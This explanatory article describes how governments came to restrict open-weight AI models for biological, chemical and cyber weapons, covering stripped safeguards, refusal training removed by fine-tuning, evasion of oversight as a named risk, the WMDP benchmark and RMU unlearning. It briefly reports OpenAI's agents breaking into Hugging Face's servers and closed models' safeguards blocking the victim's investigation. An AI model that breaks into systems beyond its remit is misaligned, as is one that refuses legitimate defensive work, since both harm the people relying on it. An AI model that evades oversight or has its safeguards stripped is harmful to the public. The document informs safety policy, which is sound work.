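# Biological, chemical and cyber weapons as the domains in which open-weight AI models are restricted

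## Open weights and the three kinds of weapon

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Companies and governments that want to limit what such a model can do mostly name the same three dangers: biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. They worry that a model able to help a pharmacologist or a network administrator can also help a poisoner or a thief, and that nobody can supervise how the model is used once someone has downloaded it.

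### What a release gives away

A language model is a very long calculation that turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and ends with a probability for each word that might come next. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random, and during training the developer's software adjusts them repeatedly until the predictions fit a huge body of text. Everything the model can then do, such as translate, write code or explain a chemical reaction, is stored in those numbers. Qwen3-235B, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 235 billion of them. At two bytes each, they take up about 470 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap external drive.

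A closed model runs only on its provider's servers. Users type into an app or send requests through an API (a channel by which one program calls another), and they receive only the model's answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, sets out a scale of openness. It starts with models a company keeps entirely to itself, followed by models available through hosted apps and APIs. Then come APIs that let customers fine-tune a model, which means training a finished model further on new data, without holding the weights. Next are open-weight releases such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1. The most open releases also include the training data and the code, with or without limits on use.

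Only that far end resembles what programmers mean by open source. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, that nobody can rebuild a model from scratch without the training data and code, so "open source" overstates what most developers disclose. The missing pieces matter much less for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run the model and retrain it.

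### Which safeguards survive

The provider of a closed model can pile one safeguard on another. Publication leaves some of them in place and strips away the rest.

| Safeguard | How it works | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | The developer leaves chosen material out of the training data | Survives best, though a user can supply the missing material later |
| Refusal training | The developer trains the model to decline certain requests | Travels with the weights, but further training can remove it |
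| Input and output classifiers | Separate programs screen each request and each answer | Optional: whoever runs the model can leave them out |
| Account monitoring | The provider looks for patterns of abuse across a customer's requests | Lost |
| Identity checks | The provider verifies customers before it grants access | Lost for downloaded copies, though a hosting company can check its own customers |
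| Withdrawal | The provider bans a user, repairs the model or shuts it down | Lost |

The first two safeguards are in the model's weights. The provider builds the others around the model, so a download of the weights does not include those safeguards.

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) rate data filtering among the most durable defences because nobody can reactivate a capability that the model never learned. They are from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its own models and so has a stake in open release. They acknowledge that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it while it runs, and that researchers do not yet know which training texts produce which abilities.

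Refusal training is much weaker, because a small amount of further training can undo it. People sometimes weaken it by accident while adapting a model to their own work. Unlearning means changing a finished model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge. Tse and colleagues cite research in which the standard unlearning methods hid the knowledge rather than removing it.

The largest models need expensive hardware and expertise to run and retrain, so Tse and colleagues expect the danger at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced groups. They also observe that one capable team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else to download. This considerably lowers the barrier to misuse, although anyone running the model must still pay for the hardware.

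Closed models are also vulnerable. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate, and thieves could in principle steal the weights, though the researchers knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. But a closed provider has a chance to notice the abuse and respond.

### Why nobody can take a release back

A company can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot undo the release. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, can delete the files, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual wrongdoers. But anyone who kept a copy can upload it elsewhere.

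Open-weight models are also harder to fix after release. When the provider of a closed model finds a flaw, it changes the model on its servers and every user gets the new version. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected file and hope that people switch, and someone who wants to exploit the flaw has no reason to switch.

Licences do not reliably prevent prohibited uses of open-weight models. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its models, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users adopted them anyway. A licence lets the developer sue violators only if it can identify them.

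A closed provider can release a model cautiously, monitor its use, and tighten restrictions later, but an open-weight developer must therefore estimate before release what others will manage to do with the model, including by retraining it. If that estimate is too low, the developer can't undo the release.

### What open weights are good for

Developers still publish weights, for reasons beyond publicity. Some research is impossible without them, including much of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Outside scientists can also use the weights to check a developer's safety claims for themselves. A hospital can run a model on its own machines without sending patient records to another company. Small firms can build on systems that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, which reduces the dominance of the few companies that can afford to train them. Local groups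 can adapt a model to a language or profession too small to interest a large provider, or run it where there is no reliable internet connection.

Control matters in emergencies too. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face wanted AI help with its investigation, but the safeguards on leading closed models blocked the work because it resembled an attack. The company used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. This is a single case of safeguards hindering the victim of an attack.

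The size of these benefits is hard to estimate. Özcan and colleagues, who favour openness where developers can show it is safe, found few studies of what open-weight models contribute to the economy, so they had to extrapolate from research on open-source software.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between closed and open-weight models matters because it is roughly how long a society has after a capability first appears on a provider's servers before anyone can download something comparable. Estimates from 2026 range from about three to eight months, and much of the variation comes from the choice of test.

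In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the leading models. It compared them using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines results from many benchmarks. For each day from January 1 to May 28, its researchers took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average gap grew to six months when they required the open-weight model to score strictly higher than the older closed model.

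Epoch AI gives two reasons why even this estimate of the gap may be too small. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones, and closed laboratories sometimes hold back their strongest systems. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the two kinds of test and concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The post also cautions that private tests may overstate it, because testers often reach open models through outside hosting companies, and a poorly hosted copy may score below the original.

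The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave an estimate at the high end. In April 2026, it tested the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro on benchmarks it chose and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the frontier.

The newest estimate of the lag is also one of the smallest. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, another composite score, and counted the days since a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's level. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Both counts start from public releases, so a laboratory may have had an equally strong model in private earlier.

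A general score is also only a rough guide to any particular danger. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, put the lag on cyber tasks at six to seven months in October 2026. By any of these figures, safeguards that only closed providers apply delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by months rather than years, unless open-weight developers also hold something back.

### Dual use, uplift and capability thresholds

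Knowledge or a capability is dual use when it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. For example, a locksmith needs a lesson on how a door lock works to let in a tenant who has lost her keys, but a burglar can use the same lesson to break in. Deleting the lesson might stop the burglar, but it would also inconvenience the tenant.

Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with a model than with the tools they already had. The arithmetic is the same for a harmless task. Suppose 50 people who have never baked try to make a soufflé with a cookbook and an internet connection, and 10 succeed. Another 50 have the same help plus a chatbot, and 18 succeed. The success rate has gone from 20% to 36%, an uplift of 16 percentage points. Take the cookbook and the internet away from the first group and the chatbot will look far more impressive, without having changed at all. Repeat the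 trial with pastry chefs and the uplift may vanish. So a claim about uplift means little until one knows who the people were and what they could use before. (Marginal risk applies the same kind of comparison to a whole release: the danger it adds beyond existing models and other tools.)

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer or a law requires extra safeguards or rules out release. Drone rules in the United States use a similar threshold, requiring hobbyists to register any drone that weighs 250 grams or more. The rule applies whether or not a particular drone would hurt anyone, because weight is easy to measure and tracks the possible damage well enough to justify a duty to register. Dangerous capability is much harder to measure, so much of the dispute over open weights concerns tests.

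Tse and colleagues think the threshold may need to be lower for open models than for closed ones. A tester can judge a closed model as the provider runs it, with its safeguards working. For an open-weight model, the relevant capability is what a well-resourced group could extract after modifying it, and a release reaches every kind of user at once. Tse and colleagues propose weighing that capability, together with who might misuse it and where people might deploy it, against society's ability to absorb the harm. These factors are sensible, but they call for holistic judgement and give no formula for combining them, so two careful developers could examine the same model and reach opposite decisions.

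### The three kinds of weapon in law

States that join the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The treaty does not list forbidden pathogens, and a laboratory may keep a dangerous one to develop a vaccine but not to make a weapon. The treaty also has no inspectorate, and negotiations on a verification system collapsed in 2001.

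The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, rests on the same idea, which lawyers call the general-purpose criterion. Any toxic chemical, and any ingredient for making one, counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or research, and keeps types and amounts that fit that purpose. Chlorine used to disinfect drinking water is permitted, for example, but it is a chemical weapon when someone drops it on a town, as investigators concluded had happened in Syria.

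The convention also has three schedules, or lists of chemicals, that inspectors use to decide where to look. The schedules do not define what a chemical weapon is, and chlorine is on none of them. Schedule 1 covers substances with almost no peaceful use, including nerve agents such as sarin, and a state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 substances in total. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with modest commercial uses. Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, a First World War weapon that manufacturers now use to make plastics. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, in The Hague, carries out the inspections. A few toxins, such as ricin, come under both the chemical and the biological weapons conventions.

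Both treaties bind states, which then pass criminal laws that bind everyone else. Under both, whether an activity is prohibited depends on its purpose. That test is hard to apply to a downloadable model, because no one can tell from the weights what the next user intends. A developer who wants to prevent misuse therefore has to restrict the capability itself, even for legitimate users such as vaccine researchers.

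No comparable treaty bans cyber weapons. Several governments openly run military cyber commands, and the members of the United Nations agree that international law applies to what states do in cyberspace but have not outlawed the tools. Treaties do cover cybercrime. The Budapest Convention of 2001 requires its members to punish unauthorised access to computers, and it extends to programs made mainly for that purpose, with an exemption for authorised testing. Whether a break-in is legal therefore depends on permission. Specialists hired by a bank to test its security may use a program to break into its systems, but someone who does so with the same program without the bank's permission commits a crime.

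## How the US government chose the domains, 2023 to 2025

In October 2023, President Biden signed an order on AI that filled 36 pages of the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) created a new category, the "dual-use foundation model", and defined it partly by the help a model could give to someone building a weapon or attacking a computer network. (A foundation model is a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks.)

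### The definition in Executive Order 14110

A model needed at least tens of billions of parameters to count, and it had to be useful across a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform well, or be easy to modify so that it would, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health and safety. The White House gave three examples of such tasks:

- "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" who want to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which officials group together as CBRN;
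- making powerful cyberattacks possible by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or concealment.

A model met the definition even if its provider had added safeguards against the dangerous uses. This rule suits open-weight models because users can remove the safeguards.

The order mainly required companies to give the government information about their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers play the part of attackers. It did not forbid anyone to publish weights. Until officials settled on better criteria, the reporting requirements applied to any model that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Meta reported about 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open-weight model of 2024, which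 was less than half the threshold.

For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations. The order's section on CBRN threats also told agencies to focus on biology, and it set up a scheme to encourage companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Chemistry was in the definition but got little separate attention. The interim list of test results that companies had to hand over named biological weapons and software exploits but left out chemical weapons.

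Three months earlier, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) had given a similar list of four examples of dangerous capabilities: letting a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, producing highly persuasive personalised disinformation, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control. The White House list left out disinformation and included radiological and nuclear weapons, but the wording is otherwise close. Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, so the paper shows that people inside the leading laboratories were already thinking in these categories, though the resemblance doesn't prove that officials took their list from it. Anderljung and colleagues offered their examples as a few salient possibilities and admitted they did not know where the line for "sufficiently dangerous" should fall.

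### Why biology, chemistry and cyber

The definition came without an argument for its examples. Five reasons seem plausible, and they fit the three domains unevenly.

| Possible reason | Biology | Chemistry | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm could be enormous | Strong | Moderate | Large, but mostly economic so far |
| Lack of knowledge is what stops people | In part | In part | Strong |
| Defence is slower than attack | Strong | Weak | Disputed |
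| The law already bans the weapon | Yes | Yes | No |
| Testers can measure the danger safely | Only indirectly | Only indirectly | Mostly |

A contagious disease spreads without further help from the attacker. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions of people, and no chemical attack has come near that, because a poison does not multiply. The Aum Shinrikyo cult's 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands, a toll closer to that of a large bombing than a pandemic. Malicious software can spread around the world, as NotPetya did in 2017, causing damage that US officials put at about $10 billion. A cyberattack on hospitals or a power grid could also kill people, but so far cyberattacks have mostly caused financial losses and disruption. On scale alone, chemical weapons would be hard to justify as a separate priority. They were probably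 included because of the habit of treating CBRN weapons as one group.

A language model mainly supplies knowledge, so restricting it helps most when lack of knowledge is an attacker's main obstacle. The order commissioned a study of open weights from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA warned that design information may not be the biggest barrier to a CBRN weapon. Someone still has to produce the pathogen or chemical, which takes equipment, materials and practical skill. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological weapons failed.

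This reason applies much better to cyberattacks. The weapon is code, and a model that can write and run code can carry out parts of an attack as well as explain them.

**Speed of defence.** Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators in Britain and the United States authorised the first vaccines that December. That was very fast for a vaccine, but more than a million people had already died. A chemical release is usually over within hours, so the useful defences are antidotes, decontamination and controlling the ingredients beforehand.

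It is much less clear whether cyber defence is slower. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) describe the basic asymmetry: an attacker needs one usable flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them. But defenders have better access to their own systems and can search them first. Anderljung and colleagues thought automated searches might help defenders more, provided they find and fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. Fixing flaws is the hard part, because a software company may publish a repair within days but a hospital running old equipment may take months to install it.

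Treaties ban biological and chemical weapons, so a developer can refuse to help build one without taking sides in a political controversy. No legitimate customer wants the finished weapon. A developer who refuses to help with a cyberattack can't cite a similar treaty. Illegality also can't explain the whole choice of domains, since fraud is illegal everywhere and the order left it out of the definition.

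To test a model's cyber capability, researchers can build a practice network, plant a flaw in it and see whether the model breaks in. This comes close to a real attack without harming anyone. Nobody can responsibly test whether volunteers can build a biological weapon, so researchers ask about related knowledge or set harmless laboratory tasks instead. The 2023 executive order directed the government's standards agency to start work on benchmarks, and gave cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples. In 2024, outside researchers published WMDP, a set of test questions covering biology, cybersecurity and chemistry.

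These reasons do not include the strength of the evidence, which would have produced a different list. Kapoor and colleagues examined two kinds of misuse in detail and found considerable added risk from open models for one of them, sexual imagery of real people made without their consent. They could cite several cases with real victims. The image models involved often run on a phone or a laptop, and NTIA noted that they fall well below the size in the order's definition. The White House dealt with such images separately, under rules for synthetic content. It seems to have chosen the domains in the definition for how bad the worst case could be, although there was not yet proof that open weights made that case more likely.

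### Why nuclear and radiological weapons mostly drop out

The order named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but work on open-weight models deals mostly with the first two. The usual explanation for leaving out nuclear weapons is that their materials are scarce and the crucial knowledge is secret.

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Producing either takes industrial plants that few states have, and international inspectors track much of the world's civilian stock. A model can't supply either material, so even perfect instructions would leave most people no closer to a bomb. A pathogen, by contrast, reproduces, so someone who obtains a small amount can grow more. Suppliers can also make DNA to order, which is why the White House emphasized screening those suppliers.

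US law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as classified unless the government releases it. A developer who trains a model on public text is therefore unlikely to have collected the most sensitive details, and outside researchers can't write a public test of them or check whether a filter has removed them. The government can test for them, and the order instructed the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, to build tools for evaluating nuclear threats along with biological and chemical ones. Nuclear weapons seem absent from the research on open weights partly because much of the relevant testing has to be done in secret.

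The argument is strong when applied to an amateur who wants a bomb, but weaker for a government that already has material and engineers. Such a government might gain from ordinary, non-secret help with simulation, manufacturing or procurement. It may also prefer an open-weight model because no provider can monitor how it uses one.

Radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, fit the argument badly because hospitals and factories use radioactive sources and the idea of a dirty bomb is no secret. They are a lower priority because they tend to contaminate an area rather than kill on a large scale, and because an AI model offers little extra help. In 1987, scavengers in Goiânia, Brazil, broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine without knowing what it was. Four people died and about 250 were contaminated. Better knowledge or a guard on the machine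 would have prevented the accident.

Specialists still discuss how AI affects nuclear weapons. In *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) report that more than 100 experts met in California in April 2026 to discuss both biological and nuclear weapons. They expect AI to affect the two in different ways. NTIA had already recommended in 2024 that researchers analyse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks separately. This is good advice, because we can learn very little about a virus from an argument about uranium.

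### The case for counting only marginal risk

By early 2024, several researchers were complaining that warnings about open models didn't compare them with other sources of information. For example, accurate information that a model gives about a dangerous pathogen might also be available in a library. Kapoor and colleagues argued for judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add compared with closed models, search engines and other technology. The group of 25 came mostly from universities and non-profit groups, though some worked for Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, which have an interest in openness.

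They proposed six steps for assessing any kind of misuse, and tried them out on the automated search for software flaws:

1. Name the threat. Here it is individual hackers, small groups or states that use a model to find flaws they can exploit.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Skilled attackers already used automated tools, some of them free.
3. Describe the existing defences. Organisations put several layers of protection around their systems and pay outsiders who report flaws.
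4. Look for evidence of added risk. They knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded at this with an open model. They also doubted that the provider of a closed model could reliably tell a criminal's search from a security tester's.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk. Defenders can use language models to search their own code.
6. State the assumptions. Defenders must keep better access to the best tools and actually use them, and better models must not shift the balance sharply towards attack.

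They concluded that the marginal risk was low at the time. This conclusion covered only finding flaws, and they said that writing malicious software would need a separate analysis.

They applied the same steps to seven published studies of misuse, on subjects from biological weapons to voice-cloning scams, and found six incomplete. The studies often described a threat without assessing what people could already do or how well society could already defend itself. For biology, they cited two early experiments in which access to a language model gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for an attack.

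This method is useful because it forces people to disagree about something specific. If one person is worried about teenagers with a chatbot and another about a state laboratory, the six steps would quickly reveal the difference. The cyber example also shows how fast an answer can go out of date. Herzog and colleagues recount that in April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws. This was a closed model, so the episode doesn't prove that open models had become dangerous. But it casts doubt on the sixth step, because the 2024 conclusion depended on better models not upsetting the balance.

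### What NTIA weighed and what it advised

A White House executive order gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public about open weights and report back. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) received 332 comments and published its report in July 2024. Under public safety, the report considered two risks: help for non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks through automated discovery of software flaws. That part of the report did not include evasion of human control, the order's third example of a serious risk. Other parts covered competition, geopolitics and social harms.

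NTIA adopted marginal risk as its test and made it stricter. A risk had to meet three conditions:

- it is greater for models with public weights than for comparable closed models;
- it is greater for these large models than for smaller models or for other technology, such as search engines;
- it comes from future releases, over and above what people can already do with the open models in circulation.

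The last condition exists because a ban on new releases can prevent only the harm they would add. NTIA cautioned that the availability of unsafe models did not make it wise to release another equally unsafe one.

The agency found little that clearly passed all three conditions. On cyberattack, it observed that free hacking tools had been spreading for years and that criminals might not bother to switch to a model. On CBRN weapons, it called the difference between what open models and other sources could provide unclear, but shortly afterwards stated that no current model gave any uplift over the internet. The footnote to that second claim cited no supporting study and offered a possible counterexample. The evidence in 2024 better supported the first, more cautious statement.

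NTIA then compared three policies. The first was to restrict the weights of certain models by banning their distribution, controlling exports, licensing access or requiring release in stages. This might keep a model trained on biological data from people who would misuse it, and might slow rival countries' progress. But it would hinder safety research, push developers abroad, and achieve little if other countries kept publishing weights. Some commenters thought it would violate the constitutional right to free speech, since some American courts have protected the publication of source code.

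At the other extreme, the government could leave developers alone or subsidise open models. This would help small firms and academics most, but officials would learn less about new dangers and have fewer ways to respond.

NTIA advised the government not to restrict any open-weight models yet, but to monitor the risks and keep the power to restrict future models. Officials would collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed one. NTIA's main reason was that the evidence did not justify either restricting models now or promising never to restrict them. It added that a ban would prevent some of the research needed to settle the question.

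NTIA recognized that monitoring might provide proof of a danger only after the dangerous model had spread, because researchers mostly study models that are already out. It proposed watching closed models for early warning. It called the lag between closed and open models the "policymaking runway", which is about three to eight months according to the 2026 estimates. NTIA had 270 days, or about nine months, just to write its report. To act within that lag, a government would have to prepare its tests, thresholds and legal powers beforehand, and NTIA acknowledged that the US government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks.

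The order's size threshold was another difficulty. Its definition covered only models with at least tens of billions of parameters, but NTIA pointed out that Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion, beat the older Llama 2 70B on a number of benchmarks. Some biological design tools had only hundreds of millions of parameters. As developers learned to build capable models with fewer parameters, a rule based on size would miss a growing number of them.

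### Thin evidence cuts both ways

An incomplete study doesn't show that the danger is small, though critics of restriction often treat the lack of proof as a reason to publish model weights. Kapoor and colleagues said that the gaps they found in earlier work did not make that work wrong.

Small experiments can easily miss a real effect. Suppose again that the soufflé trial has 50 beginners in each group, and that the chatbot really raises the success rate from 20% to 30%. By the usual statistical standard, a trial of that size would fail to detect the improvement about four times in five. Missing it hardly matters for soufflés, but an increase of that size in the number of people able to build a weapon that could kill a million would matter a great deal, and a finding of "no significant uplift" would be dangerously misleading.

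An estimate of marginal risk can also change completely with the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, lists several possible baselines, including an unaided person, the technology of an earlier year and a competitor's current model. GovAI considers marginal risk a sensible approach in general, partly because the absolute risk of a rare catastrophe is hard to estimate. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* says developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with the world before modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. NTIA's third condition uses the second kind of baseline, under which each release can look harmless compared with the last while the total danger grows.

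The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* rejects the comparison altogether, calling it a version of "everyone else is doing it" and a poor excuse when other people's lives are at stake. It also objects that this reasoning discourages developers from agreeing on a common limit. That is a serious objection to an industry-wide norm, but it is less persuasive as advice to a government deciding about one model, because the government still has to ask whether a ban would prevent any harm.

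The evidence of 2024 could not settle the dispute, so much depended on which mistake seemed worse. A government that restricts a harmless model loses research and business but can change its mind later, whereas it can't undo the release of a dangerous model. This argument for caution is strongest in biology, where the worst case is a pandemic, and weaker in cyber, where withholding a model may also leave defenders without a tool they need. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their framework could not weigh benefits against risks, so it could not be used to decide which mistake was worse.

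### Repeal and the AI Action Plan

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model and its reporting duties no longer had force as federal policy, and NTIA's report had always been advisory.

In July 2025 the new administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which was more favourable to open weights than NTIA had been. It praised them for letting start-ups, researchers and organisations with sensitive data work without depending on a closed provider, and it argued that American open models could become global standards. Developers would decide whether to publish their models. The government would encourage openness, for example by improving academics' access to computing power and helping small businesses adopt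 open models.

The plan nevertheless kept nearly the same list of dangers, though evasion of human control was no longer among the examples. According to the plan, the most powerful systems might soon pose new risks in cyberattack and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, was to work with developers to evaluate their leading models for these risks, and was also to examine foreign models.

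For biology, the plan also called for institutions that receive federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. This screening works against anyone who needs to order DNA, whether or not the model they used has public weights.

The plan set no threshold for keeping a model's weights private and did not specify what the government would do if CAISI found a dangerous capability in a model that a company was about to publish.

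## What counts as hazardous knowledge: the WMDP benchmark

President Biden's order named kinds of weapon but did not list the knowledge that would help someone make one. Anyone who wants to keep that knowledge out of a model needs such a list, or at least a way to check what the model knows. The most explicit public attempt at either is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000 (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024, *The WMDP Benchmark*). The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, led the project with the data company Scale AI.

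AI laboratories already tested their models for dangerous abilities, but mostly in private, by hand and on a few narrow scenarios. A model that fails to help with one attack might still help with another, and outside researchers could not use private tests to develop safeguards. Li and colleagues wanted a broad test that anyone could run automatically. Each WMDP question has four options, so a model that guesses at random should score about 25%.

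### The categories and the attacks behind them

The WMDP team started from threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would have to take. Experts then wrote questions that an attacker might face at those steps.

| Domain | Questions | Categories, with the number of questions in each |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,273 | Enhanced potential pandemic pathogens (233), dual-use virology (228), viral vector research (228), expanding access (135), bioweapons and bioterrorism plus reverse genetics and easy editing (449 together) |
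| Cyber | 1,987 | Weaponization and vulnerability discovery (1,242), exploitation (272), background knowledge (271), post-exploitation (182), reconnaissance (20) |
| Chemistry | 408 | General knowledge (127), synthesis (78), deployment mechanisms (65), sourcing and procurement (41), analysis and verification (21), purification (19), bypass mechanisms (15), miscellaneous (42) |

In the biological threat model, an attacker has an idea, designs an agent, builds it, tests it, learns from the result and repeats the cycle until the agent is ready for release. Li and colleagues concentrated on viruses that could cause a pandemic, with some questions on lethal agents that do not spread between people, such as anthrax. Questions on the idea stage cover the history of biological weapons, published research on making pathogens more transmissible or more harmful, and viral vectors, which are viruses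 modified to carry genes into cells. Questions on the building stage cover reverse genetics, meaning the reconstruction of viruses, and ways to obtain pathogens despite the controls on them. Other questions cover how laboratories measure a virus's properties.

Li and colleagues describe no questions specifically for the design stage, where an attacker would look up a pathogen's genetic sequence. They also chose not to add anything about releasing a pandemic pathogen beyond what the historical questions contain.

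In the cyber threat model, an intruder gathers information about a target, finds a flaw and writes code to exploit it, launches the attack, and then keeps control of the machine undetected. More than 60% of the cyber questions concern finding and exploiting flaws, and they test whether a model can read source code, machine-level code and records of network traffic. Li and colleagues emphasize this stage because it is often the hardest part of an attack, and because much less skilled people can use an exploit once an expert has packaged it.

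For chemistry, the steps are obtaining the ingredients, making the substance, purifying and checking it, moving it undetected, and using it. An attacker would have to do most of this without a regulated laboratory, which makes delicate reactions much harder to control, and ordinary suppliers would not sell to them. The questions cover explosives as well as poisons, so "chemical" is broader here than in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which is concerned with toxicity.

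The objection that equipment and materials may be bigger obstacles than knowledge also applies to WMDP. Li and colleagues gave three answers. First, laboratory automation and outsourcing may make equipment easier to get. Second, some knowledge, such as of weak points in the screening of DNA orders, helps people get around the other obstacles. Third, knowing about a more dangerous agent raises the expected harm even if most attempts still fail. The second is the most convincing because it doesn't depend on a forecast. None of the three shows how much a model's knowledge would change an attacker's chances, and measuring that takes experiments with people.

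### How to publish a test of dangerous knowledge

A public test of dangerous knowledge could teach what it tests, because it prints each question with its correct answer. To avoid this, Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels. Ordinary science, such as what mitochondria do, is harmless enough that a model should keep it. Directly dangerous material, such as instructions for making smallpox, should not appear in a public test. WMDP draws on the level in between, which includes expert virology and the skills that come before research into software flaws.

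The questions therefore test knowledge that leads up to the dangerous kind, is close to it or forms one part of it, which makes WMDP a proxy benchmark. Someone could similarly test whether a cook can make a secret dish by asking about similar dishes, basic techniques and single ingredients.

Experts then screened the questions and flagged any they considered sensitive, which the team dropped immediately. Most of the concern was about biology and chemistry, so two more experts checked every question in those domains. Outside lawyers reviewed the set against American export controls, which restrict the spread of technical information about weapons.

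During screening, Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. They gave these to Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, before and after removing hazardous knowledge from it. Both times, the model's score on the withheld questions was close to its score on the public ones. This is useful evidence that the public questions can stand in for more dangerous ones, but it comes from one small model and one domain, and the same project produced both sets of questions.

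The philosopher Nick Bostrom had named the underlying problem long before. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. His definition is far wider than WMDP's subject, since it also covers the ending of a detective novel. But several of his distinctions apply here:

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
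- An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person could work out alone. Merely learning that a nuclear bomb was possible helped other countries decide to build one.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing people towards something already public. An attacker has countless options, and a list of the ones that worry experts saves a lot of searching.

Expert screening is a good defence against data hazards but a weaker one against attention hazards, because WMDP's headings show which steps specialists consider important. Li and colleagues acknowledged that the benchmark might become a "roadmap for malicious use". The added risk is probably small, since the White House had already named the domains and scientists had discussed most of the topics in print.

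Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an enemy who notices the attempt may conclude that the idea is valuable. He cites *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir of British intelligence that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to suppress it.

Bostrom catalogued the harms of information without weighing them against its benefits. Li and colleagues had to consider both, because they also wanted to remove hazardous knowledge from models, and doing so can remove useful knowledge too.

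### Unlearning with RMU, step by step

Their method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU. Each layer of a language model turns every word of a text into a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as its input. RMU changes the model so that hazardous text produces activations that the later layers cannot use, while other text produces nearly the same activations as before.

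1. Make two copies of the model. One stays frozen for reference, and the other will change.
2. Collect two bodies of text. The "forget" set for biology consists of the research papers behind the WMDP questions, and the one for cyber consists of passages on offensive hacking from the code-hosting site GitHub. The "retain" set consists of Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues kept the WMDP questions out of training, so the model could not simply learn to miss those particular questions.
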